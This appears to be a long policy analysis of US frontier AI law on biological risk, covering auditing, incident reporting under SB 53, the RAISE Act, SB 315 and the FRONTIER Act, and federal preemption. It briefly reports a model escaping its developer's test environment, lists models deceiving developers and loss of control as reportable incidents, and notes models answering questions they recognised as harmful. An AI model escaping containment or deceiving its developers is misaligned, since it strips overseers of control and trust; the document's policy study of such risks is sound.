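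In DualChem, models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected them to refuse more often when a question had high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. This suggests that developers shouldn't treat a model's ability to recognise danger as evidence that it will refuse. Some of the answers may have been harmless, so the result doesn't show how often a model would help an attacker.

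State auditors could check, without classified information, that a company released the model with the same safeguards that testers had examined, and that it fixed the problems the testers found. A state could also require proof that CAISI had tested the released version of the model.

Illinois will require annual third-party audits from 2028. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the Illinois law with California's and New York's laws for frontier developers, and finds that only Illinois requires such audits. A Virginia law directs officials to study licensed verification organizations but places no duties on developers. It is not yet known how well the Illinois audits will work or whether there will be enough qualified auditors.

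The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk. In return, state attorneys general who opted in would receive the federal audit reports and could seek penalties. They would know more than most state officials do now, but they could not order a test that the federal scheme leaves out.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. This problem is likely to be worse in AI than in accounting because AI auditors would have so few potential clients. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire a verification organization. If six companies qualified, each would account for a sixth of the auditors' market on average.

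The bill would require a government licence for these organizations, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on their independence from the industry. A licence would give the government some leverage over a careless auditor, but the annual report would reveal a conflict of interest only after it had developed. According to Trahan's summary, the developer would hire the auditor. It would be safer for the government to choose the auditor, collect the fee from the developer and pay the auditor itself.

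The companies have even more freedom under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor what its models can do in biology, among other fields, and have an internal team check its internal controls. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks these controls again, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports.

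Unlike the June order, the accord names biosecurity. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so a company could meet its commitment by hiring a lenient evaluator. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, although Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Those standards may be the accord's most useful effect, provided the companies don't write them alone.

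Public testers can also come to depend on company support. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing, model access and technical help from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will begin by working on early detection of outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, where this support creates less of a conflict of interest. Because OpenAI and Anthropic support the lab, it would be a poor choice to judge whether their models were safe.

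### Who sees the findings and who acts on them

CAISI doesn't depend on fees from developers, but it has no permanent leader and a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación from November 2026. The agency has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

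Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring CAISI more attention and money.

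Both could be right. Testers who work close to the president can warn someone with power more quickly, but the people in power may want good news about American AI. A bad result would be harder to suppress if CAISI published its main results. In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, called on the White House to publish its review framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accept that some parts may have to stay secret but ask for the standards, requirements and structure. They also warn that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

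For biology, CAISI could publish which version of a model it tested, when it ran the test, which threshold it used and whether the model passed. It could keep the questions and answers secret. Only the developer and the agencies responsible for laboratories and DNA suppliers would need more detail.

Even a well-publicised finding may have no effect, because the June order creates no power to block a release. The order also rules out reading its provisions as authority for compulsory licensing. If the government's testers found a serious danger, they would have to persuade the developer to wait. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the country needs clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi 2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*).

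Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. Trahan's summary gives no deadline for the Secretary's decision. The word "imminent" also leaves a gap, because testers may find that a model gives novices much more help than before without any sign that someone is about to misuse it. Such a finding should at least delay the release of an open-weight model.

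### Testing again after changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. Developers release new models so often that an annual audit could easily miss one that a company released and replaced between audits. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, would have required audits twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked for one. The power to request audits is more valuable than the fixed schedule, because a director who learned of a dangerous new ability could request one at once.

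The FRONTIER Act would leave the Under Secretary to define which changes to a model are substantial. A definition based only on extra training would be too narrow, because a company can connect a chatbot to a biological design tool without retraining either. The company's own staff would know about such a change first, but they might not want to delay the launch. Embedded evaluators would be the next most likely to notice it in time.

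Nobody can test every altered copy of an open-weight model, so the developer's test before release has to estimate what other people could make the model do with more training or new tools. CAISI or a foreign institute can repeat the test when better tools appear and warn DNA suppliers and laboratories if the danger has grown.

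## Setting safety duties for AI developers and enforcing them

Evaluators can find that a model is dangerous, but they usually can't make its developer do anything about it. Three states have passed laws that put duties on frontier developers. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect the same day, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

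Congress has only a pending bill on safety duties for AI developers, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it, though a member of the new Congress could reintroduce it.

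The California, New York and Illinois laws share long passages word for word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on the other two, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already work as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. The laws differ mostly in reporting and penalties.

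| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt | Same as California | Same as California |
| Developers with the fuller duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years; further duties above $5 billion and $10 billion |
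| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same | Same |
| Biological weapons | Named, where the model gives "expert-level assistance" | Same | Same | Named, where the model's help is "not publicly available" |
| What developers publish | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Same | Same, plus an audit report | Same, plus an audit report; the framework must meet federal minimums |
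| Reportable incidents | Harm from a catastrophic risk; model theft or loss of control that injures or kills; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Same, but theft and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt |
| Ordinary report | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours, to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
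| If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle serious safety risks | No section on this | Same as California | No section on this |
| Largest fine for a missed report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | $1 million a day |
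| Who can seek it | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in |

All four texts leave out most biological design tools, partly because of the computation threshold. They also cover only "foundation models", which must be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on DNA probably doesn't qualify, however much computation was used to train it. To cover such tools, legislators would have to change this definition as well as lower the threshold.

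### Keeping promises the company wrote itself

The main duty in each text is to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk and how it would respond to an incident. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published such documents voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. SB 53 made these commitments binding, so a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it.

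An obvious objection to California's law is that it requires honesty rather than safety. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above a certain level of biological ability without a particular safeguard, and the company does so anyway, California can sue. But the company could instead change the framework, release the model, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. A company that had promised little would be even less constrained. The legislature seems to have understood this, since it found that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

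The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. A federal rule could, for example, require every framework to include a threshold for biological uplift. The bill is weaker on what happens after an outside verifier finds a problem. The largest developers would have to say how they were responding to the verifier's recommendations, and could face fines for missing a report or misleading the government, but the bill's list of violations doesn't include failing to carry out a recommendation.

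Developers have supported some of these duties but have tried to avoid having to comply with several versions at once. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

California adopted a much narrower version of that idea. Its Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule only if that rule is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Illinois has a similar provision that also requires equivalent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. New York would still require a copy of every report sent to federal officials. This condition is sensible because it keeps the state informed without subjecting the company to a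 second set of rules.

### What counts as help with a biological weapon

The state laws and the federal bill define dangerous biological help differently, and the difference could decide a case. Under the state laws, a model's help counts only if it is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, while under the FRONTIER Act it counts only if it is not publicly available. All four texts also exclude risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model.

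The exclusion makes sense for a chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia entry, but much of a chatbot's value lies in applying public knowledge to one person's problem. For example, a model may work out why a user's experiment failed using only textbook facts, even though the diagnosis itself appears in no textbook. That looks like expert-level assistance, but under the federal wording the developer would have a better chance of arguing that the help was already publicly available.

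Uplift depends on whether the model helped, regardless of whether the facts were secret. Congress could keep the exclusion for plain information and use the states' wording for everything else. Officials would still have to decide what an expert would have said, which is hard without biologists.

### Most incidents need a victim

Under the three state laws, the theft of a model or the loss of control over one is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, by someone who stresses that they are not a lawyer, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, and reads the bill as covering any model that escapes its testing environment.

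When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Under the bill, the developer would probably have had to tell the government within 72 hours. Under SB 53, a developer would have to report an escape that injured nobody only if the model had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

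For biological misuse, though, the federal bill has the same gap as the state laws. The trigger that fits a user who gets help with a weapon is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which appears to require harm, although a warning is most useful before any harm occurs.

JD Supra describes an earlier, broader version of New York's law that covered known or suspected occurrences of critical harm "or increased risk thereof" and listed unauthorised use of a model among its examples. Reports would have gone to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The amended act uses California's definition and sends reports to the department that regulates banks and insurers.

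### The case, hour by hour

In the earlier example, a user connected through a foreign server and got several weeks of help from a Californian developer's model. Suppose the developer's staff find the conversations at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 and conclude that the user has had serious help towards a biological weapon, but nobody has fallen ill. For comparison, suppose also that the FRONTIER Act is already law.

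| Law | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | None |
| RAISE Act | None | None |
| SB 315 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | None | None |

The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Any responsible developer would still call the FBI, but these laws don't require it to do so while police could still arrest the user or stop the parcel of DNA.

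Three weeks later, at 9 a.m. on Monday 22 March, the developer learns that the user has released the agent and that more than 50 people are seriously ill. Every deadline starts at that time.

| Law | Urgent report, while lives are still at risk | Ordinary report | What the recipient of the ordinary report could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Police or another suitable authority, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 23 March | Office of Emergency Services, by 6 April | Review it; pass it to state leaders, state agencies or the federal government |
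| RAISE Act | Same | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 25 March | Review it; pass it to any other government body |
| SB 315 | Same | Emergency management agency and attorney general, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 25 March | Review it; pass it to state leaders, state agencies or the federal government |
| FRONTIER Act | Law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 23 March | Under Secretary, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 25 March | Review it; the Secretary of Commerce could then restrict the model |

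The police could investigate, ask a court for a warrant and warn the health department. The state offices could do much less. None could order the developer to change the model, and none has a duty to warn the DNA supplier. If the victims live outside California, New York and Illinois, their own state might not receive a report. New York's office could send that state a report directly, because New York law allows the office to share with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include Canada. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also notes this power. California and Illinois can tell the federal government, but their lists of recipients don't mention other states or countries.

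The timetable also depends on the developer knowing more than it probably would. The developer has to connect an outbreak to one account among millions, and to have reason to think that enough people are affected. If only five people were in hospital on 22 March, it could argue that no catastrophic risk had yet materialised. Doctors would normally notice the outbreak first, and the developer might learn from the police that its model was involved.

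### A duty to report before anyone is ill

Legislators could close the gap by also requiring developers to report credible evidence that a user has obtained substantial help towards a biological weapon. Developers should send the report to the FBI within 24 hours and a copy to the federal body that tests models, since the user's conversations would also reveal a weakness in the safeguards.

The main argument against such a duty is that it would produce too many false alarms. Suppose people have ten million conversations about biology with a model in a week, ten of them are dangerous, and an automatic detector is right 99.9% of the time. It would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations along with the ten dangerous ones. Requiring the company to report them all would overwhelm investigators and bring many students and researchers under suspicion. The duty should therefore start only when trained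 staff have read the conversation and found the threat credible. That would give the company a reason not to look too closely, so the law would also need to require some monitoring.

New York might be able to extend its list of reportable incidents without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets its office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, though a developer could argue that this doesn't allow the office to add to the list.

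An employee may be able to report a danger before the company has to. In California and Illinois, a developer can't punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health from a catastrophic risk. If a manager in the case decided to keep quiet about the conversations, a safety analyst who reported the company might well be protected. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the conversations by chance would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent section. Congress should add one, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows what the company found.

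### Who would read the reports

California and Illinois send incident reports to emergency managers, and New York sends them to a financial regulator. These agencies are unlikely to employ a virologist. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, which could fund the hiring of one, but California's SB 53 includes no such fee.

The office can check paperwork and deadlines without a biologist, but it needs one to question a company's claim that its new model gives novices no meaningful help. All three laws let the state pass incident reports to the federal government, but they can't require a federal agency to reply.

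Even a good specialist may not see the evidence, because companies can black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. Biological test results are among the material they have most reason to withhold. Under the state laws, companies must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years, but they don't automatically have to send the state a copy. The FRONTIER Act would require them to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary. For biology, this may be the bill's most useful improvement on the state laws, if the Under Secretary's staff can understand it.

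### Fines and the first year of enforcement

Fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Mondaq reports that earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act set fines starting at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before negotiations cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

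A daily fine gives a company more reason to correct a violation quickly. If a developer filed an incident report 30 days late, California could seek at most $1 million, while the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $30 million. The states' fines for missed reports also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that had trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these laws for failing to do so. The federal bill would cover both large and smaller developers.

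The New York and Illinois laws haven't been enforced yet because neither is in force. California's attorney general has been able to sue under SB 53 since January 2026. The first official figures on how that law is working should come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed and the attorney general must start publishing annual summaries of reports from employees.

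Few incidents in the first summary would be weak evidence that models were safe, because California doesn't count most of the events regulators might learn from unless someone is hurt. A stolen model that nobody has yet misused, for example, wouldn't count. Developers also have to send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Officials may learn more from those summaries than from the incident reports, but the summaries are confidential.

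### The power to stop a model

None of the three state laws gives an official the power to take a dangerous model off the market. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines that phrase more loosely than it sounds, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, officials could therefore use the power against a model that greatly helps novices before they know of anyone planning an attack. A developer would surely dispute that reading, and a court might agree that "imminent" must add a further requirement, so Congress should clarify this in the bill's text.

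The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts particular uses or groups of users, or that allows a model to operate only with certain safeguards. In the hypothetical case, that might mean blocking advanced biological help for unverified customers until the developer had fixed the weakness. The order would also cover modified versions of the model unless it excluded them. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, so it would not stop an unconnected person from running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

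The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer applied on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired on day 45. A final order lasts 90 days, so a model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding to renew the order.

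The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until a final order exists, however, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire after 45 days without replacing it, the developer might never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the order was lawful. The Secretary or a chosen hearing officer would also be judging the Secretary's own decision.

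A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for one violation that lasted the full 45 days of a provisional order. If the company earned $20 billion a year from the suspended model, obeying would cost it about $2.5 billion in revenue over the same period. The civil fine alone might therefore not be enough to make it comply, although fines for several violations could add up. A court injunction or the criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison, would be harder to ignore.

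### One federal office or several

The federal government's reach and access to secrets matter most once officials have decided that a model is dangerous. Putting a single office in charge would also let the developer know whose instructions to follow. The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders and from conflicting orders from different agencies. It would protect them much less from political pressure, since the Secretary works for the president.

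Under the same provision, nobody else in the federal government could step in on those grounds if the Secretary did nothing. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so the Secretary would have a reason to hesitate before shutting down one of the country's most valuable products. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them. The bill doesn't require either official to consult the specialists in the health agencies or the Energy Department's laboratories.

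Congress could leave the power to stop a model with the Secretary and make warnings harder to ignore, rather than give that power to several agencies and accept more mistaken blocks. The head of a health agency or an Energy Department laboratory could have the right to demand a written decision within, say, 72 hours. The bill already requires the Secretary to tell Congress within three days of issuing an order. It should set the same deadline for telling Congress about a decision not to act on a formal warning, because under the present text Congress might not find out until people were ill.

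## Writing the rule that says when federal law displaces state law

If Congress gives the Commerce Department power over frontier models, it must also decide what happens to the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. The FRONTIER Act would do this in one 41-word sentence, which Representative Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, is already rewriting. If the wording is too broad, states will lose safeguards that no federal rule replaces, but if it is too narrow, developers could face conflicting demands from several governments about the same model.

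### How federal law displaces state law

Federal law can override state law in three ways. In *express* preemption, Congress states in a statute which state laws it overrides. In *conflict* preemption, a court finds, even without such wording, that nobody could obey both laws or that the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to do. In *field* preemption, federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that a court concludes Congress left no room for state law. Bullock points out that courts rarely, if ever, define the field broadly enough to override every state rule about an important technology.

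Conflict and field preemption both depend on existing federal rules, and Congress has passed hardly any for frontier models. Anyone who wants to displace the state laws on frontier developers therefore needs an express preemption clause from Congress or an argument based on the Constitution itself.

The Constitution limits state laws even when Congress has not acted. Because it gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. Most of the farms that had to change were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating them.

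The Supreme Court ruled for California, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses in other states operate. The justices disagreed about how to weigh a law's burden on trade against its local benefits, but a majority kept a test under which courts can strike down a law whose burden clearly outweighs its benefits.

California's SB 53 would probably pass that test. It treats Californian developers the same as developers elsewhere, and publishing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model. A law that forced developers to build a separate model for one state would be easier to challenge.

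### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing nearly any law aimed at AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The bill set no federal rules in their place. Supporters later renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to new federal broadband money. They also exempted generally applicable laws, those that treat AI like anything else. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

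Republicans tried again in November by seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill. That month President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and in December he acted without Congress.

### What the president and the FTC can do alone

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme.

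An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Constitution makes itself, federal laws made under it and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is mainly an instruction to federal officials, and it binds other people only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. A federal agency can override state law with a binding regulation if Congress has authorised it to regulate the subject, but not with a policy statement, which only explains how the agency reads the law. The president can have government lawyers challenge a state law in court, but a judge then decides whether federal law or the commerce clause already overrides it. After *Ross*, a commerce-clause challenge will be hard to win against a state that treats all developers alike.

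The administration argues that existing federal law already displaces some state AI laws, so Congress doesn't need to pass a new law to do so. In the December order, Trump asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The argument is that if a state makes a developer replace a true answer with a misleading one, the developer can't obey the state without deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids. The statute that bans deception would then override the state law through conflict preemption, and the FTC's statement would only describe that effect.

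On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that would treat state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right that the statement would not bind a court, but a judge could still agree with the FTC's reading of the statute.

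The theory has little bearing on biological misuse, because neither a chatbot that refuses to help with a pathogen nor a company that publishes its safety framework is deceiving anyone.

### Pressure on the states

The administration has had more effect through pressure than through court rulings. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced it with a less demanding law in May 2026, before any court ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, because critics had called the original law burdensome well before the executive order. In Virginia, the threat to broadband money influenced legislators' decision to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). They held back even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for naming the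 state laws it considered onerous.

The White House intervened most directly in Utah, where it opposed HB 286, a bill from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. Fiefia favors leaving catastrophic risks to the federal government and child safety to the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required safety plans and incident reports, given whistleblowers a right to sue, and made large developers publish a child protection plan if their chatbots were popular enough with minors.

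On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and viewed it as "an unfixable bill". The letter had no legal force, and a House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but the bill did not pass the state Senate. In June Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have had other issues in mind, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

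On 20 March the White House released a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would let states keep enforcing generally applicable child-protection laws. It has no effect unless Congress enacts it.

### The three-year bar in the Great American AI Act

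Trahan and Obernolte released their first text, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in June. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft preserved generally applicable laws, rules on what happens after a company deploys a model, and common-law remedies, meaning the rights to sue that judges have developed.

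Some commentators thought this wording would displace only the three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks courts would probably apply it more broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any law connected with AI, but arguably broader than "expressly regulates", which would cover only laws that name the subject.

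He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, and cites another case about Californian pork. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court blocked a state ban on certain sales because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and Congress had barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. The producers in *Ross* had no such federal statute to rely on. Under the reasoning in *Harris*, courts could block a state rule about chatbots if developers could comply only by changing how they train their models. A requirement that chatbots refuse dangerous biological requests might well be such a rule.

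The draft would also have displaced laws unrelated to biology. Trahan's office names a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year bar. They warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Given Bullock's analysis, that fear is reasonable. Even a state law that courts upheld could spend much of the three years in litigation.

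Opinion on the draft only partly followed party lines. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology industry associations among its supporters and the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, among its critics. Two Democrats and two Republicans joined the sponsors in backing the draft, but the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

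Bullock considers the draft's federal framework the best anyone had proposed. He points out that xAI can comply with California's law by publishing a bare, general document, whereas the draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality. He would accept losing state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports in return for strong federal duties on the same subjects. He mainly objects to losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the models may be much more dangerous.

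### Section 9(b) and the proposed floor

In July the sponsors put a narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, regulate the companies and people who deploy or use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' use of AI.

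The word "new" makes it unclear whether SB 53 and its counterparts would survive. California could argue that its duties aren't new, because they applied before the federal law did. A developer could reply that Congress also banned states from enforcing such laws, which suggests it meant to displace existing ones too. In its July summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. A court might give little weight to a sponsor's summary, so Congress should either name the laws it wants to displace or set a date that separates old duties from new ones.

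On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, which she calls "floor preemption". The federal bill would displace weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. She had not released the full text by the end of November. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

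### Matching the subject to the federal duties

Bullock advises drafters to displace state law only on subjects the federal law covers. For instance, a federal law on incident reports could replace state laws on incident reports and leave other state laws in place. Section 9(b) comes much closer to this than the June draft did, but it is still poorly suited to biological risk.

Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the federal reporting duties apply only to developers of frontier models. The part on incident reporting refers to safety or security incidents involving "an AI model", with no size limit. A state could therefore lose the power to make the developer of a dangerous biological design tool report a theft, even though no federal rule would require that report. The state could argue that the part covers only frontier models because its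 heading refers to "frontier AI", but it might have to persuade a judge. Replacing "an AI model" with "a frontier model" would avoid the problem.

States would also be unable to fix the main weakness in the federal reporting rules. Under the current bill, a developer that discovers a user getting serious help towards a biological weapon has no duty to tell anyone until somebody is hurt. Section 9(b) would displace a state law requiring an earlier report, because it reserves that subject for federal law. Congress should either require earlier reports in the federal bill or let the states require them.

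In other ways the clause is narrow. It covers disclosures, audits, approvals and reports, but not direct limits on what a model may do. Read literally, it would stop a state from asking a company for a report on a dangerous model, but not from banning the model. A developer would surely argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and might win. But if Congress wants a single national decision on whether to withdraw a model, it should write that into the clause rather than leave courts to infer it.

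### A floor, a ceiling or some of each

A federal ceiling gives developers one set of rules, but states can't compensate if those rules are weak or the Commerce Department doesn't enforce them. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, but developers might then have to meet the strictest state's standard everywhere, even though voters in other states would have no say in it.

For biological risk, Congress could displace state reporting rules while setting only a federal minimum for safety. It could set one form and one deadline for incident reports, and require developers to send copies to the states that want them. States could then require stronger safeguards but not a different report on the same event. This would remove much of the duplication that developers complain about without making the Commerce Department the only judge of what is safe enough.

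A federal floor also doesn't protect a company from conflicting state laws, such as one that requires it to keep suspicious conversations and another that requires it to delete them. Each state could claim that its law is more protective than the federal rule. Congress would have to settle such conflicts itself or authorize an official to do so.

### When displacement starts and ends

Section 9 has no separate start date, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. The federal duties would come later. Suppose the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and courts decided that section 9(b) covered existing state laws.

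| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | States lose the power to enforce their rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| 28 December 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks and its rules for licensing auditors |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's duties on frameworks and audits would have started |
| 1 July 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor to check that they follow it |

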